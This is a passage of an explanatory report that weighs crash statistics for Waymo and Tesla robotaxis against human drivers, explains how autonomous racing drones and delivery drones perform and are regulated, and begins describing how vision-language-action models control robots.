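During the years IIHS studied, Waymo's driverless service operated roughly within San Francisco itself, which is dense and has a high crash rate. The wider urban area includes many calmer suburbs. Kusano and colleagues give a rate of 5.86 police-reported crashes of all kinds for the county. If IIHS had used that rate instead of 2.40, it would have estimated a reduction of about 73% for the city.

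Police in San Francisco also seem to record few minor crashes. Injuries occur in 68% of the county's police-reported crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. California's higher damage threshold for reporting doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because Los Angeles has the same threshold and its share is 45%. If many of human drivers' minor crashes go unrecorded, a comparison of all crashes will understate Waymo's advantage.

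For these reasons the 35% figure is probably too low. Waymo's 90% reduction is less certain than it looks, because the company applies a national estimate of unreported crashes to a city where the rate of underreporting may differ. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 85%.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The average human crash record includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark describes how people actually drive, which is worse than they could drive. Waymo replies that its cars change the status quo, which includes these drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. This doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars crash less than sober, attentive drivers. But even if impaired and inattentive people drove hardly any miles, they would have to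 account for 82% of human injury crashes for everyone else to do as well as Waymo. If they accounted for half, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than everyone else.

Waymo's taxis mostly compete with sober professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data on those drivers' mileage and crashes at different severities. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for people driving the newest cars, and Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. This suggests that Waymo's advantage does not come merely from modern brakes and safety equipment, but the comparison does not separate good drivers from the rest. There is therefore very strong evidence that Waymo outperforms the average driver on these streets, and good but less direct evidence that it outperforms a careful one.

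A total built up over several years mixes results from old and new software. Waymo says recent miles dominate because its fleet has grown so quickly. An earlier edition of Waymo's page reported 544 fewer injury crashes, the same 82% reduction as in the June 2026 totals, which implies about 663 expected and 119 observed. Subtracting those from the June 2026 totals to isolate the miles added since leaves about 360 expected crashes and 63 observed, also 82% fewer. In the 2023 study, which covered only 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 85%.

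Both the earlier and later pages imply three serious crashes, although human drivers would have had about 20 more over the added distance. Waymo may have done extremely well, or some police reports may not have arrived. A good average doesn't guarantee that the next software update will be safe, as the school-bus fault of 2025 illustrates.

Both analyses exclude freeways from the human record and from Waymo's, so the comparison is fair but applies only to other roads. IIHS found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the cities it studied happened on freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, which is a reason not to assume that the results from city streets apply there.

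Waymo chooses where it operates, but its benchmark largely removes any advantage from choosing easy places, because it uses human drivers in the same areas. Not all of these areas are easy, since the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Atlanta offers a further check because it was new to the company. Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there over its first 5.4 million miles.

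Weather and time of day are harder to match, because no one has enough data on how many miles people drive in storms or at night. Failing to match time of day probably makes Waymo look less safe by comparison. In the IIHS data, 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and night driving is generally more dangerous.

Differences in speed limits are a more serious problem for the IIHS study. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study occurred on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A fifth of the human drivers' crashes, but none of Waymo's, occurred on roads with a limit above 45. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from slower streets. Waymo's weighting by small areas of the map accounts for this better, though the same area can contain both fast and slow roads.

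Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference in injury crashes between Waymos and human drivers. A Waymo on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of the 64 cars that crashed in the IIHS study were empty. But Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

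Crash rates per mile don't account for how much driving a trip requires. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to involve a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. If a fleet drives extra miles to collect passengers, each trip carries more risk than the rate per mile suggests. But Waymo's injury rate is so much lower than human drivers' that its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile a person would have driven to lose their advantage. That also answers much of the concern that cheap robotaxis could cause more crashes by increasing traffic.

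### How many miles a conclusion about deaths would need

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could go a long time without one. In 2024, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison with Waymo. In Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash.

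If people would average three fatal crashes over some distance, a fleet that is exactly as safe has a probability of $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of having none. A fleet with no fatal crashes therefore needs enough miles for people to average three before the usual standard of evidence is met. More generally, the required distance is

$$m = \frac{u_k}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the human rate per mile, $k$ is the number of fatal crashes the fleet has had, and $u_k$ is 3.0, 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8 for zero, one, two or three of them.

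| Fatal crashes the fleet has had | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 140 million |
| 1 | 400 million | 220 million |
| 2 | 520 million | 290 million |
| 3 | 650 million | 350 million |

At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the data for earlier years. Waymo had three serious crashes through June 2026, a count that includes fatal crashes. Unless police reports are missing, at most one other crash can have been fatal by then.

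At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's two are encouraging, but a fleet that matched the IIHS rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The true benchmark may also be lower than 2.2 per 100 million miles, because many of the fatal crashes in the IIHS data probably happened on faster roads than Waymo's cars usually use. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to reach a conclusion.

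The more driverless cars reduce deaths, the fewer miles researchers need to show it. If the cars were half as deadly as human drivers, a four-in-five chance of showing it would require about 900 million miles with the IIHS death rate as the baseline, or 1.7 billion with the national rate. If they reduced deaths by 80%, about 300 million or 500 million miles, respectively, would be enough.

To get an earlier answer, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results support the idea that the cars prevent deaths, but simulations of past crashes provide little evidence about new kinds of mistakes that only software makes.

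### Tesla and other companies

Waymo's record does not show that other companies' driverless cars are as safe. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that seemed serious enough to report to police, nearly all in 2023. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked Cruise's mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

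Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026 and published its first safety report on the driverless service on 22 October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

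Three million miles is enough to support a claim about injuries if the count is right. A fleet that has no injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would average nine probably has a rate at least two-thirds lower than theirs. For crashes that deploy an airbag, the same reasoning supports only a reduction of at least a quarter. Tesla's benchmark looks plausible, since nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, a little below the 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. But Tesla's service runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, so a fair benchmark would leave out the dangerous hours after midnight.

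The report can show almost nothing about serious injuries and deaths. At Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average less than one serious crash in 3.1 million miles, so one would expect none from them too.

The federal crash reports also cast some doubt on Tesla's figure of zero. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, including one that put someone in hospital. The newsletter is highly critical of Tesla, but it draws on reports the company filed itself.

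Test drives may explain the conflict. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. The four crashes in driverless taxi service happened at about 5 miles per hour or less. If the hospital case was one of those tests, it does not belong in the driverless record. Even if it does belong there, one injury crash in 2 million miles is fewer than the roughly six that Tesla's benchmark predicts.

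The 24 crashes amount to 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in the IIHS study, but this repeats the mistake of comparing minor contacts with police records. EVWire describes two Tesla crashes from mid-2026 that another driver caused while the Tesla was stationary. If 22% of the 24 were serious enough to report to police, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's rate would be 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate. If half were, Tesla's rate would be 6, well above the human rate. NHTSA now excludes more trivial contacts than it did in the years IIHS studied, so the share is probably higher than 22%, but someone would have to judge each case to determine whether Tesla's rate is above or below the human one.

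Motorhead emphasises that crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much more. They had reportedly driven a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and more than a million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On these figures, crashes per mile fell over the summer, so the rise in crashes doesn't show that the cars are getting worse.

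Motorhead's more important finding is that a remote operator was controlling the car in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January. In four of those crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote driver in control at the time of a crash. A crash under remote control isn't evidence that the software drives badly, but when a person has to take over, those miles are weaker evidence of how well it drives.

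Tesla has much larger mileage totals, but they don't show whether driverless cars crash less than human drivers. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether its December 2026 figure included supervised driving. Tesla's safety data for the driver-assistance system in customers' cars cover far more miles, but a person at the wheel can prevent the software's mistakes from becoming crashes. Tesla compares that system with a US average that it estimates from crashes in which at least one car needed towing, but even a perfect comparison would measure the safety of the person and the software together.

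All of this evidence comes from the United States. Baidu and other Chinese companies also run driverless taxis, but Waymo's results in Phoenix or San Francisco don't show whether those taxis crash less than human drivers. Testing that would require the companies' crash reports, their driverless mileage and the crash rate of human drivers on the same Chinese streets.

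## What autonomous drones do better than human pilots

Machines and people are easier to compare in drone racing than in driving, because both fly the same course in similar aircraft and the first to finish wins. Autonomous drones have been winning races against champions since 2022, and the best now fly a known course faster than the champions they have raced. People are still better at recovering from collisions and coping with unfamiliar conditions.

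The potential advantage of autonomous drones in paid work such as delivery and inspection is that one person could supervise many of them. There is much less evidence about how well that works than about how well autonomous drones race, which few employers need them to do.

### How a racing drone flies itself

A human racer wears goggles that show live video from the drone and steers it by radio. An autonomous racer has to do everything with the sensors and computers it carries. MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, does this with a single camera on a drone that weighs just under a kilogram. As Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe it, the system works in four steps:

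1. The camera takes 90 pictures a second. A motion sensor measures the drone's acceleration 1,000 times a second and its rotation 2,000 times a second.
2. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a racing gate, and other software finds the gate's corners. The system has a map of the gates and knows their size, so it can work out the drone's position from where the corners appear in the picture.
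3. A program called a Kalman filter combines this position with the motion-sensor readings to estimate where the drone is, how fast it is moving and which way it is tilted. Engineers call this state estimation.
4. The policy turns that estimate into a command for each motor, 500 times a second.

The third step is necessary because both sources of information have weaknesses. Motion-sensor readings arrive quickly, but their errors soon add up. The camera provides an independent check, but only when it has a clear view of a gate. In a simplified version with one dimension, the filter calculates

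$$\hat{x} = p + K(z - p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

where $p$ is the distance to the gate predicted from the motion sensor, $z$ is the distance measured by the camera, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_z$ are their typical errors. Suppose the prediction is 10 metres with a typical error of 30 centimetres, and the camera gives 9.6 metres with a typical error of 10 centimetres. $K$ is then 0.9, and the estimate is 9.64 metres. If a poor picture raises the camera's typical error to 90 centimetres, $K$ falls to 0.1 and the estimate is 9.96 metres, close to the original prediction.

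The policy itself is tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It learned to fly through reinforcement learning in simulation. Research teams use different scoring formulas, but a simplified one looks like this:

$$r_t = a\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + b\,v_t - c\,k_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate, $v_t$ measures how well the camera can see that gate, and $k_t$ is 1 if the drone has just crashed and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each matters. Points that come sooner count for more, so the policy learns to fly fast. The second term rewards it for keeping the gate in view, since a drone that can't see any gates soon loses track of its position.

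### From simulation to a real track

A policy trained only in simulation will fly badly if the real drone behaves differently from the simulated one. One remedy is to measure the differences, as Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) at the University of Zurich did for Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, they describe flying Swift around the track while an external motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to measure how far off the drone's own position estimates were and how its movements differed from those in the simulator. They then added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.

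The organisers of the Abu Dhabi race banned external tracking, so the Delft team instead varied the simulated drone during training. The team changed motor strength, air resistance and other properties by as much as 50%, so the policy had to cope with a wide range of drones that probably included the real one.

Faster policies were less reliable. The slowest policy, which had trained with some of the widest variation, completed 38 of its 43 flights. A faster one completed five of seven, though seven flights are too few for a precise success rate. The simulator predicted completion times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not accurately reproduce the position errors that come from the camera.

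The drone's flexible camera mount was another source of error, since a crash or repair could shift the camera's angle. At a distance of 10 metres, an error of two degrees shifts a gate's apparent position by about 35 centimetres, and the gate openings were only 1.5 metres wide. After a crash, the team flew a lap with one of its safer policies, and a program then searched for the camera angle at which the expected outlines of the gates best matched the pictures. In ten simulated tests, this method reduced the average error to less than one degree in every direction.

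### Races against champions

In 2022, Swift flew three-lap races on an indoor track with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Its opponents were Alex Vanover and Thomas Bitmatta, who had won international titles, and Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift.

Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper. Those 15 wins in 25 races are not enough to show that it was the better racer overall. If each race had been a coin toss, it would have won at least 15 about a fifth of the time. There is stronger evidence that it was faster. Its best race was half a second quicker than any human pilot's, and only two of its ten defeats came from being slower. Four came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent.

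Swift's advantage came partly from reacting faster. It took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots averaged 220. At 22 metres per second, roughly the top speed on that track, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots sat on the ground and could not feel the drone accelerate. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, while theirs took 120. Swift also took tighter turns, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it planned further ahead than people, who plan about one gate ahead.

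The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 was a harder test because the organisers supplied the drones and chose the hall and track. Competitors had to fly two laps through 11 gates. The best human pilots and the best autonomous drones then met in a knockout tournament, which MonoRace won.

| Round | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 seconds | No finishing time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 seconds | No finishing time |
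| Final | No finishing time | No finishing time |

MonoRace's three wins in a row could easily be luck, since an evenly matched racer would manage that one time in eight. The times are better evidence, because MonoRace's best was about two and a half seconds faster than the fastest human time in the tournament, 19.14 seconds. That human time came from a close heat between two people, so both had reason to fly as fast as they could. MonoRace reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour. According to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026), it was the first autonomous drone to beat a human pilot in an international racing competition.

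Most of the other teams' drones could not beat champion pilots in 2025. Those from KAIST and Fly for Future lost their quarter-finals to human pilots without recording a finishing time. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant, which reached 43 kilometres per hour in the time trial, less than half MonoRace's top speed, but still finished on the podium in several events.

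A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026, beating a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, an account on TII's own website, describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead and waited for it to make a mistake. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. TII's drone flew the fastest autonomous lap of the event, in 12.03 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama. The Delft team was second with 12.83 seconds.

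Racing also depends on tactics, as Kim showed. A pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, and one who is behind can take more risks. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind.

### What happens when conditions change

In all these races, the drones flew indoors through gates whose shape and approximate position they already had on a map. They have trouble when one of these conditions changes.

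Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had during training. A change in lighting could make it fail, while human pilots hardly notice such changes. More than three years later, Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting could also affect the camera on TII's drone.

Autonomous drones also perform worse without external measurements. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with instruments for measuring its true position. In an arena without these instruments, engineers couldn't use such measurements to tune the system, and the drone was only competitive with a champion.

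MonoRace avoided that problem, but it depends on rectangular gates. Human pilots can fly through a gate of another shape without training for it, while Bahnam and colleagues would have to change how their system finds gates.

MonoRace's drone could keep flying despite serious sensor faults. Electrical interference spoiled between 8% and 75% of the pictures on ten of its flights, and it could finish the course with half of them corrupted. On the worst flight, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture and passed through one gate before hitting the next. Its motion sensor also reached its limit in hard turns and gave false readings, which caused several crashes. The team solved this with software that detected the false readings and replaced them with the acceleration calculated from the motor commands.

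Autonomous drones still struggle badly around other aircraft. MonoRace could not detect them, and in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into one that it was about to lap. In a similar race in January 2026, two of the four drones clipped gates almost immediately and a third spun off course. Turbulence from a nearby drone can also disturb the sensors. Kim complained of the same "dirty air" but could correct for it.

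Simulated air combat avoids many of these difficulties. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. But the simulator gave the program exact information about the other aircraft, so the result is better evidence of its manoeuvring than of its ability to interpret real sensor data. DARPA later flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16 but did not publish who won.

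### Delivery

Faster racing could help commercial drones indirectly. Bahnam and colleagues point out that autonomous drones usually fly slower than their most energy-efficient speed, so better control could extend their range. But a delivery drone has no gates to navigate by, and it has to deal with wind, wires, other aircraft and people in gardens.

In automated delivery, software flies the aircraft and a person supervises. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, has proposed rules based on this arrangement. The drone would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. A flight coordinator, who would not need a pilot's certificate, would oversee the drone and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The coordinator would give high-level instructions through the automated system rather than steer the drone directly.

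The proposal doesn't set a standard number of drones per coordinator, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several at once case by case. That number will matter a great deal to large operators such as Zipline, a delivery company that wants approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). If each flight took 20 minutes and the service ran for 15 hours a day, about 2,900 drones would be in the air at any moment. Zipline would need about 2,900 people on duty if each coordinated one drone, but about 145 if each coordinated 20.

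Costs depend on the same ratio. Suppose a coordinator costs $40 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. Supervision costs about $13 per delivery if each drone needs its own coordinator, and about 67 cents if one person oversees 20. A courier in a car who earned the same and made as many deliveries would also cost about $13 per delivery, so a drone with its own full-time supervisor saves no labour.

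Having each remote worker oversee many vehicles is riskier with drones than with driverless taxis. When a blackout in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, its cars could at least stand still, but a hovering drone uses up its battery. If a sudden storm affected hundreds of drones, nearly all of them would have to return or land without waiting for human help.

Drones could be safer than couriers even if they sometimes hurt someone. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, so a five-mile round trip by car has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of involving one. If each drone delivery replaced such a trip, drones would be safer as long as they caused injuries less often than that. Showing this by the usual standard of evidence would take about 300,000 deliveries without an injury, which Zipline would fly in less than three days at its proposed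 maximum. However, a courier who carries several orders at once drives fewer miles for each, so drones might have to meet a stricter standard. A collision with a passenger helicopter would also be far worse than a typical car crash, and a few days of safe flying would provide almost no evidence about that risk.

Drones must also avoid one another, which the racing drones did badly. Delivery companies do much of this before take-off, using software that compares planned routes and changes those that conflict. Flytrex, another delivery company, reported nearly 10,000 flights a month in airspace it shares with other operators (sUAS News, 2026, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries*). Drones on planned routes are easier to keep apart than racers heading for the same gate. But Zipline's maximum would amount to almost four million deliveries a month, and Uber and Zipline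 aim for one million a day by 2029 (Daleo, 2026, *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet*). Success with nearly 10,000 flights a month is only weak evidence that the method will work at that scale.

### Inspection, crop spraying and firefighting

Autonomous drones are well suited to inspecting power lines and railways, because the route is known in advance and the drone can stay away from obstacles. Under current US rules, though, they often save little labour, because a pilot or a chain of observers must normally keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this is a serious limitation after disasters, when damage may extend for dozens of miles. If an observer can follow a small drone for half a mile in each direction, inspecting 40 miles of line requires 40 observation points. With permission to fly out of sight, one person could supervise the whole flight.

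Good flying is only part of an inspection. A drone may photograph every pylon faster than a crew could climb them, but the inspection is worse if the software or person reviewing the photos misses a cracked insulator. A fair comparison would have drones and crews inspect the same structures, and count the faults each missed as well as the hours and money each spent.

In crop spraying, a drone can follow a programmed pattern over a field and switch its spray on and off at the edges. The farmer or contractor still chooses the chemical, the dose and the day. The clearest safety benefit is that nobody is on board when the drone flies low near trees and wires. But crewed aircraft can carry far more. The Air Tractor AT-802A, a large spray plane, holds 800 gallons, or roughly 6,700 pounds. The FAA proposal would limit a drone to 1,320 pounds including its load. If half of that were spray, the drone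 would need about ten trips to deliver what the plane could in one.

Several drones flying together could make up some of the difference, depending on how many one operator may use. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), gives the proposed limit for an ordinary agricultural permit as 10 active drones, while *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, from the law firm Pillsbury, gives 25. Small drones may be better suited to small or awkward fields, where a plane spends much of its time turning, but the plane's capacity is a strong advantage on large, open fields.

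Firefighting demands more judgement from the machine, which has to find a fire, distinguish it from harmless sources of heat and decide where to drop water. The finals of XPRIZE Wildfire, an international competition with $11 million at stake, tested autonomous systems in Alaska in the summer of 2026. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* recounts that Anduril, an American defence company, entered a fleet of autonomous aircraft and failed to detect either of its first two test fires. It had less than two hours of its eight-hour period left for the third. Anduril received $2.2 million, but no one won the grand prize.

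Those failures are evidence that firefighting drones weren't yet reliable, even with a well-funded company behind them. They don't show how much better a human crew would have done, because that comparison would require crews to search for the same fires under the same conditions. Detecting fires is also a separate ability from flying, so a drone can hold its course and still miss smoke.

### Rules on flying beyond the operator's sight

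Since 2016, most commercial drones in the United States have flown under rules called Part 107, which normally require an individual waiver to fly a drone out of the operator's sight. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace many of these waivers with standard permission to fly up to 400 feet above the ground. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate, which involves closer FAA supervision, for larger fleets, heavier drones or flights over more crowded areas.

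The main limits for permits, as DLA Piper and Pillsbury summarise them, are:

| Work | Maximum weight, with load | Active drones per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 pounds | 25 |
| Civic work, such as public safety | 110 pounds | 25 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 pounds | 10 or 25, depending on the summary |

Under the earlier assumptions about flight times, 100 drones could make 4,500 deliveries a day, so a service of the size Zipline proposes would need a certificate.

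The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way. Drones would yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, but pilots of crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would sometimes have to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

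A small drone can pick up another aircraft's broadcast with a lightweight receiver, but it needs cameras or radar to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, and these add weight and cost. Requiring pilots to carry a transmitter may therefore be cheaper than equipping every drone with cameras or radar.

Pilots of low-flying aircraft object that they would have to avoid drones they can barely see. A drone flying at the proposed speed limit of 87 knots and a spray plane flying head-on towards it at 120 knots would approach each other at more than 100 metres per second. A pilot who first noticed the drone 300 metres ahead would have less than three seconds to avoid it. The pilot's instruments might not help, because the proposal would forbid drones from using the standard broadcast system, ADS-B Out. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that critics call this a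 "one-way visibility gap". The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The association's members compete with spraying drones, but the danger is real if neither aircraft can reliably detect the other.

Some drone operators argue that removing direct manual control would remove a safeguard and halt services that depend on skilled pilots. The strength of this objection depends on the situation. A remote pilot may choose a better landing place than the software, but can't help if the radio link has failed, and can't control 20 drones at once. Other operators complain that they would still need FAA approval for every area where they fly. A coalition of them said the proposal "effectively becomes another waiver system".

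The FAA's final rule is late. A June 2025 executive order set a deadline that DroneXL (2026) gives as 1 February 2026 and DLA Piper as 2 April, and the FAA missed both dates. In January it reopened public comments on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft detectable. A 2024 law sets another deadline, 7 December 2026. On 3 December Ryan reported that the rule was still under review at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had received it by 10 July. Even after publication, companies will need time to obtain permits and certificates, and industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* describe the rule as a starting point for commercial growth.

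If the final rule keeps the proposed reporting requirements, it could also make drones easier to compare with human pilots. Operators would have to report each drone's flight hours, along with losses of control, unplanned landings and any flight that causes more than $500 in damage. Researchers could then calculate accident rates from mandatory reports, whereas for driverless cars they still rely on companies to volunteer their mileage.

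## How multimodal models are turned into robot controllers

MonoRace's tiny policy can only fly through gates, but a kitchen robot asked to put a cup in the sink has to find the cup, recognise the sink and work out how to grasp a handle it may never have encountered. Robot recordings alone rarely cover all of that, so engineers start with a multimodal model that has already learned from text and pictures, and train it further to output movements. The result is a vision-language-action model, like the one Kripner and Straka fine-tuned for their chess arm.

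### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a robot with one arm and three cameras receives the instruction "put the cup in the sink". A typical model turns this into movement in five steps:

1. Software divides the words and pictures into tokens, the units that the model processes. The instruction becomes about six tokens. If each picture is 224 pixels square and each token covers a square of 14 by 14 pixels, the three pictures become 768 tokens.
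2. The pretrained model, which engineers call the backbone, converts the tokens into lists of numbers that represent what each one means in context. The numbers for the part of the picture that shows the cup now reflect the fact that the instruction mentions it.
3. An action head, often a smaller network called an action expert, combines these numbers with the arm's joint positions. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short series of target positions. At 50 targets a second for six joints and a gripper, one second of movement takes 350 numbers.
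4. The arm's motor controllers move the joints to each target in turn.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the model calculates the next chunk.

The third step can be fast because the action expert does not have to process the pictures again. *VLAFlow* (2026) describes a design in which the action expert reuses the backbone's results.

Engineers must also choose how much of each chunk of predicted movement the robot carries out before the model uses new observations to predict the next one. The policies in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study by the Toyota Research Institute, predict 1.6 seconds of movement, and the robot performs the first half before they replan. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid that completes all 1.6 seconds before replanning. If a cup slips just after a chunk begins, that humanoid's arm follows the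 old plan for another second and a half. Replanning more often allows quicker corrections but needs more computing, and consecutive chunks may conflict, for example if one moves the arm to the left of a tap and the next moves it to the right.

### Discrete action tokens

A language model already predicts the next token, so the simplest way to make it control a robot is to turn movements into tokens too. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides the range of each movement into 256 intervals and represents each interval with a token. Training minimises

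$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid o, \ell, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens for the demonstrated movement, $o$ is what the robot sensed, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct next token. This is behaviour cloning, one token at a time. Language models learn text with the same objective, so engineers can mix web pages and robot recordings in one training run.

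Encoding movements as tokens limits precision and speed. If 256 intervals cover 180 degrees of shoulder rotation, each is 0.7 degrees wide, or about 7 millimetres at the end of a 60-centimetre arm. Engineers can make the intervals finer by encoding small changes in position instead of the joint's full range. Speed is harder to fix. If the model takes 5 milliseconds per token, it needs 1.75 seconds to produce the 350 numbers for one second of movement. Physical Intelligence's FAST method reduces the number of tokens by compressing each chunk, much as JPEG compresses a photograph.

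### Flow matching and diffusion

The main alternative produces the whole chunk at once, as continuous numbers. Flow matching does this by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into one plausible movement. If half the demonstrators went left around a bottle and half went right, some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one. A network that simply learned the average demonstrated movement would produce a path straight into the bottle.

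In training, a program mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$$

The number $\tau$ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the demonstration. The network learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration by minimising

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \ell, \tau) - (A - \varepsilon) \right\|^2\right]$$

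where $v_\theta$ is the direction that the network predicts and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of $\tau$. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to aim for. As *π_RL* (2025) explains, the model starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in steps of size $\delta$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \ell, \tau)$$

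For example, if the demonstrator turned the elbow 10 degrees and the noise is −2, the halfway mixture is 4 and the correct direction is 12, the difference between 10 and −2. In use, a model that starts at −2 and predicts 12 at each of ten steps adds a tenth of 12, or 1.2 degrees, each time and ends at 10.

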